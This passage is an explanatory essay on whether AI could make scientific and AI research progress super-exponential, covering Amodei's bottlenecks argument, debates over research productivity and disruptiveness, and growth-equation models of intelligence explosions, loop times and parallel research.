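# Can AI make scientific progress super-exponential? Which research problems scale fast enough

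## What the question is and how scientific growth is measured

Scientific research turns labour, equipment and time into results. AI systems already do part of the labour, and economists and forecasters ask what would happen if AI supplied almost unlimited amounts of it. The answer differs by field, because some research involves waiting that extra labour does not shorten. For example, a project that needs 20 successive experiments takes 20 days if each one is a one-day experiment on fast-growing bacteria, but a century if each one follows patients for five years, however clever the researcher is.

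Cycle time is the time from starting an experiment to being able to use its result in the next one: a day in the first project, five years in the second. Serial depth is the number of steps that must come one after another because each needs the last one's result. Here it is 20. No project can finish sooner than the two multiplied together:

project time ≥ serial depth × cycle time

The formula does not include width, the number of experiments running or researchers working at the same time. A thousand laboratories cannot start the second experiment any earlier if its design depends on the first one's result. Width helps when experiments are independent. If none of the 20 five-year experiments needed another's result, the serial depth would be 1, and 20 teams could finish in five years. Five teams would need four rounds, or 20 years.

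Intelligence shortens the thinking part of each cycle. Suppose a human scientist adds ten days of analysis and planning to every experiment. The bacterial project then runs in 11-day cycles and takes 220 days. An AI that did the thinking instantly would cut that to 20 days, an elevenfold gain. In the patient project, the same AI would also save 200 days, but that is about half of one per cent of a total of more than a century. A cleverer researcher might also find a method that needs only ten experiments, which would halve the length of both projects, so the minimum time depends on the method.

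### Linear, exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so each doubling takes as long as the last. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Singular growth is an extreme kind of super-exponential growth in which the model's curve reaches infinity at a finite date. In the table, every quantity starts at 1 and takes ten years to double for the first time.

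| Growth | 1st doubling | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 4th doubling | Time to grow 1,024-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | 80 years | 10,230 years |
| Exponential | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 100 years |
| Super-exponential, not singular | 10 years | 5 years | 3.3 years | 2.5 years | 29 years |
| Singular | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | just under 20 years |

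The doubling time shrinks in both of the last two rows. In the third row, successive doublings take 10/1, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 years and so on. The sum of these times grows without limit, so the quantity is finite at every date. In the singular row, each doubling takes half as long as the last. The sum 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on never exceeds 20, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. Nothing real becomes infinite, so some limit outside the model must take over before that date.

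In their survey of economic models, *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek borrow two terms from the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones. "Type I" is a growth rate that rises without bound, and "Type II" is infinite output in finite time. They also list a milder possibility, a permanent rise in the growth rate, such as the Industrial Revolution's shift from near zero to over two per cent a year. A field that jumps to ten times its old speed and stays there belongs with this milder case, because it has sped up only once and its growth is not super-exponential.

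### Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence"

The best-known statement of the bottleneck problem is Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called "famous". Amodei is a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and asks what it could do in five to ten years. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add little because data and society limit progress.

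Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposes considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking how much and how soon being smarter would help with a task, given everything else the task needs.

Amodei names five things that can limit what intelligence can do. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at a fixed rate and many experiments must be run in sequence. The second is missing data, as in particle physics, where there are too few accelerator results to choose among the many theories. Third, some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a far greater intelligence could predict them only slightly further ahead. The fourth is the constraints people impose through law, habit and ethics, and the fifth is physical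 law. Amodei expects some of these limits to weaken over time as intelligence finds ways around them, for example by inventing a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment.

He forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thinks a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes the rate of these discoveries could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on lucky searching. They also often come late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Many of the discoveries began as small projects that few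 people thought promising.

This evidence is suggestive, but Amodei does not separate the years when no one had the idea for CRISPR from the years when people had the idea but lacked experimental results. That distinction matters most here because more intelligence would remove the first delay but might do little about the second.

Amodei does not expect a hundred years of progress in one, because experiments and hardware have a "latency" and need a certain "irreducible" number of repetitions, and because too many things would have to go right the first time. Yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, which over ten years is the same average speed. The fixed delay explains the difference. If the next century of biology contained a chain of eight three-month experiments, completing it would take at least two years, but a ten-year period would have room for 40 such experiments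 in a row. Ten centuries of progress, each with its own chain of eight and each waiting for the last, would need 20 years, so the thousand-year figure works only if most discoveries do not wait for earlier ones. Amodei does think that many, perhaps most, are independent. He also considers clinical trials a smaller obstacle than many people assume, because treatments with large effects pass through them faster.

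### The same progress on different scales

Amodei measures progress in years of what human biologists would have achieved without AI. This unit requires choosing a scale of progress only when someone estimates what those years would have brought. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 over the twentieth century. Amodei treats this as nearly a doubling, so another century's worth of progress would double it again, to 150. Someone who treated it as a gain of 35 years would expect 110.

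Amodei's cancer example has the same feature. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year. If they keep falling by that percentage, they will drop by 87 per cent in a century, and the 95 per cent reduction that Amodei thinks possible will take almost 150 years. If they instead fall by the same absolute amount each year, they will reach zero after 50 years. Over a few years, the two patterns are almost impossible to tell apart in the data.

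Economists often measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Most models assume that TFP grows exponentially, but Philippon (2022) found in *Additive Growth* that it grows linearly. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, US productivity has followed a straight line for about 90 years. When growth is linear, the percentage growth rate falls over time. For example, an index that gains 2 points a year grows at 2 per cent when it stands at 100 and at 1 per cent when it stands at 200. Someone who expects exponential growth would take that decline as a sign that innovation is failing, although it is normal for linear growth.

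Philippon's result may not hold as a general law. A contributor to *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited an analysis in which exponentials fit the longer-run record better under a fair comparison, and the straight line's recent advantage came mostly from assumptions about random error. In Philippon's own account, the size of the yearly increase changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Over a long enough period, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would look much like an exponential.

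The choice of what to count matters at least as much. Papers are easy to count, and the number per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023, according to a calculation by the information scientist Vincent Larivière reported in *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?* (Matthews, 2025). Counting drug approvals gives a cure the same weight as a drug that adds a few months of life, which is what Amodei says the average cancer drug does. Counting proofs can also mislead, even though they seem the cleanest unit because a proof is either valid or not. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other mathematicians left the area, and he thought that few people afterwards understood it as well as the earlier community had.

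### Research productivity before AI

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the standard baseline. It treats the growth rate as the effective number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers climbs, productivity per researcher must be falling, and the paper found this pattern across industries, products and firms. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Keeping up that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means that the productivity of a chip researcher halved about every ten years over roughly four decades.

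The figure depends on counting in doublings. Equitable Growth asked in *Should-Read*, a comment on an early version of the paper, why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Forty years of doubling every two years multiplies chip density by about a million. Research productivity over the period rose more than 50,000-fold when counted in transistors added per researcher, but fell 18-fold when counted in doublings. Both counts are correct, but Bloom and co-authors' measure is the relevant one for whether growth can accelerate, because exponential and super-exponential growth are defined by percentage growth rates.

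Newer work challenges the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracks the patents of US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose, and the link between firms' growth in patenting and their growth in output per worker stayed fairly steady. The growth that firms achieved apart from their patenting declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives a plain-language version, suggesting that ideas may just be harder to sell. How far this overturns the older result depends on whether a patent today contains as much of an idea as one in 1980, which patent counts can't measure. Both findings could be true if firms now divide similar advances into more patents.

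Falling productivity per researcher does not by itself mean slower science. The post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that ideas get harder to find while humanity gets better at finding them, and that over the long run the second effect has generally outweighed the first. On that view, the slowdown of the past 50 years is an exception to a long-run pattern of acceleration. Abundant AI researchers would further increase our ability to find ideas.

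### More papers, and perhaps no more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more research would help much. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they consider, stayed constant or slowed. They call this the production-progress paradox. Besides Bloom and co-authors, they cite a survey in which scientists rated Nobel-winning work from later decades about as important as earlier work, and a count of distinct phrases in paper titles that stopped rising in the early 2000s. They also cite a fall in the share of Nobel-winning papers less than 20 years old at the time of the prize, from 90 per cent in 1970 to 50 per cent in 2015, though that could mean that recognition now takes longer.

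Their remaining piece of evidence is the most disputed. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the twentieth century. They used the CD index, which looks at how later papers cite a given paper. Let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

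CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A score of 1 means later authors cite the paper but none of the work it built on, and a score of −1 means they always cite it together with its predecessors. With F = 6, B = 4 and R = 10, the score is 0.1.

If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers with a perfect score in the data. A bug in the plotting software had left them off the published histograms. Most of these papers had no listed references, but when the critics checked a random sample of 100 such papers, 93 did have references that the database had missed. These errors are more common among older papers. Removing the perfect scores eliminated almost all of the decline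 in disruptiveness for papers and reduced it for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research. It included editorials, obituaries and Captain Underpants books, which have no references because such works never do. They also ran the critics' statistical model, which treats papers without references separately, on their own original data. The disruptiveness index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, close to the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). INSEAD, Park's business school, reported that *Nature* published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. By then the critics had softened their title to claim that the artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, according to VUB, their university in Brussels.

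The index probably did decline, then, but by less than the original curve shows. It is much less clear whether this means progress declined. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, showed that the index drifts downward because the literature grows. R rises as more papers cite more references. In the example above, doubling R from 10 to 20 cuts the score from 0.1 to 0.07 even though the paper hasn't changed. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (August 2026), a reanalysis by Petersen and co-authors found a possible rise in disruptiveness between 2005 and 2015. In the social sciences, Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors concluded that a high score seldom marks a breakthrough, according to the blog post *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note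 that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures and won its creators a Nobel Prize, does not count as disruptive on this index.

The defenders' best evidence is that many different kinds of studies find a decline. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, the large majority of which report a decline, including some based on the text of patents or on similarities between products. Park, Leahey and Funk are among its authors, who found the studies largely by tracing citations to four papers in the same literature, two of which Funk co-wrote. One listed study, particularly relevant to growth, found that the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the absolute number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Science therefore did not slow down, but it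 took a vastly larger effort to produce breakthroughs at the same rate. Narayanan and Kapoor concede something close to this. They think progress has clearly declined relative to inputs, but are less sure about total progress.

If their explanation for the paradox is right, AI could make it worse. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, and when papers multiply, readers rely on the ones that are already famous, so new ideas get less attention. Career incentives also reward publishing more. Making papers easier to produce is then like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about quality, since errors in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields even before generative AI. And they fear that accurate predictions will lead scientists to keep bad theories, as happened when astronomers added epicycles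 (small circles within a planet's supposed orbit) to the Earth-centred model of the heavens.

A reader objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concerns AI much like the language models of July 2025, while forecasts such as Amodei's concern far more capable systems. The objection seems right about errors, since better AI could find mistakes as well as make them, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to projects that already try to find them. The argument about attention is harder to dismiss, because as long as human readers decide which results a field builds on, producing more papers can't shorten the time they need for reading. AI systems that read everything and chose the next experiment themselves would escape this limit, but they would still have to wait for each experiment to finish.

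## When AI that improves research makes growth faster than exponential

When AI systems do the research on AI, each improvement gives the field more or better researchers, who can make the next improvement sooner. A new cancer drug, by contrast, does not add to the number of cancer researchers. The mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Whether such a loop speeds up or dies away depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find, a relationship economists already had an equation for.

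### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995 as a model of technology in general:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and the rate of progress is the amount A increases per year. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that measures how productive each researcher is.

λ (lambda) is how strongly the pace responds to more researchers at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers double the pace. If λ is 0.5, twice as many raise it by only 41 per cent, and doubling it takes four times as many. In Jones's model λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

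β (beta) is how fast further progress gets harder. Its effect is easier to see in the percentage growth rate, which is the rate of progress divided by A:

percentage growth rate = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a constant number of researchers, percentage growth in A keeps slowing if β is above zero, because each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). If β is 0.2, the growth rate falls by 13 per cent with each doubling. If β is 1, the growth rate halves with each doubling, and A grows linearly.

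Steady exponential growth therefore needs a growing workforce, and the ratio λ/β is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of researchers. For Moore's law, about 20 doublings of chip density took an 18-fold rise in researchers, which is a little over four doublings, so λ/β was about 4.8. Those are high returns, but chip density didn't grow faster than exponentially, because the chips didn't supply the extra researchers and companies had to hire them.

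### AI as the research workforce

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let C be compute, the computing power available for running AI researchers, and let A be their efficiency, the amount of research that one unit of compute yields. Then

L = C × A

If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives

rate of progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

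percentage growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

When compute is fixed, growth is faster than exponential only if λ is larger than β, because each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| β | 2nd doubling | 3rd doubling | 4th doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Slower than exponential |
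| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Super-exponential, infinite after 41 months |

Adding compute would speed up growth in every row. Modellers often hold compute fixed to see what software could do alone. As Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, developers can use better software in research almost at once, but they usually have to wait years for the manufacturing and construction that better hardware requires.

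In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use r for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ passes β, but their values can otherwise differ widely. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, the exponent is 1.8 and the ratio is 5.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers usually estimate λ/β by comparing historical growth rates, as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains. The ratio is above 1 if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research effort behind them. For example, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff at leading AI companies about 2.4-fold, which gives a ratio of 1.07 when both are counted in doublings.

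Tadepalli compares this figure with earlier estimates, including one for chess programs by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho and one for computer vision by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. The most cited estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Estimate | Area | λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
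| Tadepalli | Mainly efficiency in running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill also studied reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. Their range for it was the widest of the three, from 0.38 to 2.71.

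Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three areas and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months, so a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that, with the same numbers, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months. The model must fail at that point, which is only two months after the tenfold speed-up.

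The λ of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, although duplicated work should keep the figure at or below 2. Technology has no natural unit, which probably explains the discrepancy. Tadepalli points out that historical data can determine ratios such as λ/β but not the separate values. If λ is 1 and the ratio is unchanged, β is 0.72, each doubling takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up still takes only about 23 months.

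A smaller gap between λ and β matters much more. With the same first doubling of 4.5 months, the equation reaches infinity after 19 months if λ exceeds β by 0.39, after more than five years if it exceeds it by 0.1, and after 54 years if it exceeds it by 0.01. Li and colleagues show that if a forecaster is certain that λ is larger but cannot rule out gaps arbitrarily close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite. They also find that when improvements arrive at random times, someone who expects the explosion in two months is as unsure of the date, in proportion to the wait, as someone who expects it in two years.

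The estimates could be too high or too low. Compute grew rapidly over the same period as the software, so some of the apparent software gains may be due to compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains at large scales but small ones at small scales. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such changes may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, and that better training data may account for much of the rest. If so, λ/β would be lower than the historical estimates when compute is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, which would raise the ratio. Researchers are also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill counted people who had published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. They concluded that the evidence for an explosion is suggestive but weak, and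 that experiments would settle more than further analysis of old data.

C in the equation covers only the compute that runs the AI researchers, but they also need compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how well extra research labour can replace experiments. The two versions of their model gave opposing answers because they make different assumptions about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

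All these estimates describe a future in which AI does all the research. For today's AI, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. The paper roughly estimates that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents arrived, and that it is rising.

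### More researchers or better ones

The equation L = C × A models AI progress as a growing number of equally able researchers. Ord says it therefore describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion" and leaves out growth in intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

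That holds if AI can already do every part of the research. Tadepalli's model starts earlier, when AI still can't do some tasks and efficiency alone is not enough. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute, which includes doing them better as well as with less compute.

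An explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve fast enough, and no amount of one makes up for too little of the other. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks faster and faster, but the tasks that people do still limit progress. Improving only capability spreads the same compute over more tasks, so each gets less.

Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the time horizon measured by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. If tasks become rarer in a regular pattern as they get longer, each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that remains for humans. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to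 software and the rest to compute.

On these figures the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion needs both to be above 1. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws, only capability in 37 per cent, only efficiency in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen. The more useful finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the draws. No draw produced an explosion when efficiency progress was in its slowest fifth, but 85 per cent did when it was in its fastest fifth.

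The capability figure assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. Real models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. If models still can't do a few short but essential tasks, 3.45 is too optimistic.

### Super-exponential growth without a singularity

In the standard equation, growth reaches infinity in a finite time whenever λ is larger than β, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Even if that fraction is 99 per cent and the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings take only a century in total.

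Ord's first point is that this comes from the choice of equation. Economists raise A to a power because it is convenient and covers many kinds of growth, but other formulas also produce acceleration. His counterexample is

rate of progress = A × log A

The percentage growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate instead of multiplying it, so the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, which is too slow for a singularity. A grows doubly exponentially, meaning its logarithm grows exponentially. If A starts at 2 and its logarithm doubles every ten years, A is 4 after ten years, 16 after twenty, 256 after thirty and 65,536 after forty.

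Such growth could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and having more colleagues made each one slightly more productive, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues. The inventor Ray Kurzweil favoured the same formula, partly because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

For any formula f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A)

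taken from the starting level upwards. For f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral is 1, so growth is singular. For A × log A it is infinite. Raising the logarithm to a power even slightly above 1 makes the integral finite again, so very few formulas give growth between exponential and singular. Ord says that the possibility would be little more than a footnote if feedback really were continuous.

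### Loop time

AI improves AI in rounds rather than continuously. An AI system designs improvements, a company builds them into a new system, and only then can the new system start the next round. Loop time, which Ord calls "generation time", is the length of one round.

If loop time is constant, growth cannot be singular, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount. For instance, if every round adds A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 but stays finite, although the continuous version of this rule is singular. Li and colleagues also find no singularity in a continuous model with a fixed delay. However short the delay, growth is doubly exponential. In the long run, the number of doublings completed so far is multiplied by about λ/β during each delay. With Chan and colleagues' values and a delay of three months, it would rise by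 about 39 per cent every three months.

Singular growth is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord's theorem states that growth is singular exactly when two conditions hold:

- the loop times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ and so on have a finite sum, and
- A rises above every limit as the rounds continue.

The first condition is the hard one to meet, and a small difference in how fast the rounds shorten can matter more than a huge difference in what each round achieves. Suppose the rounds take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A hundred rounds take 5.2 years and 10,000 take 9.8 years, but the total grows without limit, so growth is not singular. Ord shows that this is true even if every round multiplies A by 2^A, which is far faster than exponential. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 101 years, and growth is singular even if the nth round adds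 only 1/n to A.

Doubling time can fall even if loop time stays fixed. If yearly rounds multiply A by 2, then 4, then 16, the doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then 3. It can keep falling towards zero, which makes growth super-exponential, but with one round a year A never reaches infinity in a finite time.

### Solomonoff's example, with and without a minimum

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of singular growth in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years and AI takes over the research that keeps this going. After the first doubling, the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, the fourth three months, and so on. The doubling times (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...) add up to four years, so computing speed becomes infinite at year 4.

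This assumes that each doubling is as easy as the last, or in the growth equation, that λ is 1 and β is 0. If progress gets harder, with a β of 0.2 as in the Moore's law figures, each doubling takes 57 per cent as long as the one before, and growth becomes infinite at about year 4.7 instead of year 4. The roboticist Hans Moravec found that the speed doesn't have to double each round for this to happen. If the nth round takes 2/n² years, infinitely many rounds fit into 3.3 years, but if it takes 2/n years, they take forever.

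A minimum loop time changes the result completely. Suppose every round takes at least three months. That is short for a new generation of chips, but according to Chan and colleagues, large AI training runs can take about that long today.

| Date | Speed without AI researchers | With AI, three-month minimum | With AI, no minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 2.8 | 4 | 4 |
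| Year 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 | 8 |
| Year 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 | 16 |
| Year 4 | 4 | 32 | Infinite |
| Year 5 | 5.7 | 512 | – |
| Year 6 | 8 | 8,192 | – |

From year 3.5 onwards, speed in the third column doubles every three months, increasing 16-fold each year. The growth rate has stopped rising, so growth is now exponential, but speed doubles eight times as often as it did at the start.

Growth settles at that pace because each round brings one doubling. It would stay super-exponential if later rounds each brought more doublings than earlier ones, and would become linear if each round added only a fixed amount. Ord finds a fixed percentage per round quite plausible, but he offers no measurements to support this judgement.

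He gives more support for the minimum itself. Different ways of improving AI have very different loop times. Developing a successor to today's chip-printing technology takes decades, improving the training process takes months, and changing the software tools around a model takes seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so a model that kept rewriting its tools without changing itself would probably soon run out of improvements.

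### Ord's phases of an explosion

If loop time has a minimum and each round brings a similar percentage gain, Ord expects an explosion to have these phases:

- Phase 0: People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the pace they can manage.
- Phase 1: AI does more and more of the work and loop times fall. The growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential.
- Phase 2: Loop times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
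- Phase 3: Improvements run out, growth slows, and AI levels off at some high level.

In this account, growth is super-exponential only during the change from human to machine speed. The eventual speedup in AI research depends on how far loop times can fall. Progress in phase 2 would still be very fast. Ord points out that research at ten times the human pace would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the curve kept the same shape.

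Growth in intelligence could stop at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data, and any of these limits might be far below the highest intelligence that physics allows. Forecasts that assume a perfectly rational AI after the intelligence explosion leave out this possibility.

### Recognizing singular growth in data

Before year 4, the two AI columns in the table for Solomonoff's example are identical, so measurements from those years could not show which path AI was on. Ord shows more generally that, unless the form of the equation is known in advance, no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out singular growth, because the outcome depends on what happens at levels that AI has not yet reached. For example, if AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, and the pattern continues, growth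 keeps accelerating but capability is finite at every date, so there is no singularity. Crossing Cunningham and colleagues' 15 per cent threshold would show that AI progress was feeding on itself at that moment, but they note that the feedback could weaken later.

The choice of scale matters less for singular growth than for super-exponential growth, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date.

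Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. An AI that gets 99 per cent of tasks right makes one mistake per 100 tasks on average. At 99.9 per cent it makes one per 1,000, and at 100 per cent the number of tasks between mistakes is infinite. METR's time horizon works in much the same way. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Ord therefore suggests tracking loop times directly and thinks governments could require AI companies to report them.

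### Feedback between fields of research

So far the equation has covered a single field. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several sectors that help one another. For example, better chips run more AI researchers, which can improve both chips and software. This feedback loop is joined by an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth is explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

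A simplified version with two sectors shows why a little automation elsewhere can matter. Suppose the amount of AI labour depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance. Suppose also that if AI does 5 per cent of the research in a sector, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises that sector's research effort by 0.05 per cent. Growth is then explosive when the following sum is greater than 1:

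(AI's share of software research × λ/β for software) + (AI's share of chip research × λ/β for chips)

On the lowest estimate for software, the 0.83 from computer chess, software alone falls short of an explosion even with full automation. But the Moore's law figures gave a λ/β of 4.8 for chips, and 5 per cent of that is 0.24. Adding this to the software figure gives 1.07, just enough for an explosion.

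The loop through the economy could also speed up growth. If machines can replace workers in production, they can build more machines, and output grows exponentially even without new technology. If technology improves as well, output grows super-exponentially. Trammell and Korinek give the example of robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second. They are less sure that automating research alone would have this effect. Growth rates might stay bounded, depending in part on how much research can run in parallel.

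Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI progress. It reached a singularity within six years of software research being fully automated, with 5 per cent automation in the other sectors. The simulation does not forecast when software research will be fully automated. It also assumes that the returns seen in past trends continue at levels of research effort far beyond any on record. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have mostly tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year. Growth in the model can still explode when some tasks resist automation, but only if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

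The simulation also has no minimum loop time, since by Ord's theorem it could not reach a singularity if it had one. That assumption is easiest to defend for small software changes, which developers can test and deploy within hours. It is much harder to defend for chips, because a better design helps only after factories have made the chips and data centres have installed them. If those steps take years, much of the six-year period could pass before the gains from automating chip research add anything to the loop.

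## How far research can be done in parallel

λ is usually below 1, meaning that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work, spend time coordinating, and wait for earlier results. Better organization can reduce the duplication, but researchers still have to wait for any result their next experiment depends on.

### Duplicated work and coordination

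Suppose a problem has ten promising approaches and ten researchers each pick one at random. On average they cover 6.5 approaches, while twenty researchers would cover 8.8. Doubling the number of researchers therefore increases the approaches covered by only 35 per cent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.43. *Coordination frictions and economic growth* (Gabrovski, 2023) models how this lack of coordination affects growth. In the model, firms choose research projects without consulting each other, so some innovations never happen and the economy grows more slowly.

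If the ten researchers divide the approaches among themselves, they cover all ten, but an eleventh researcher then has nothing new to try.

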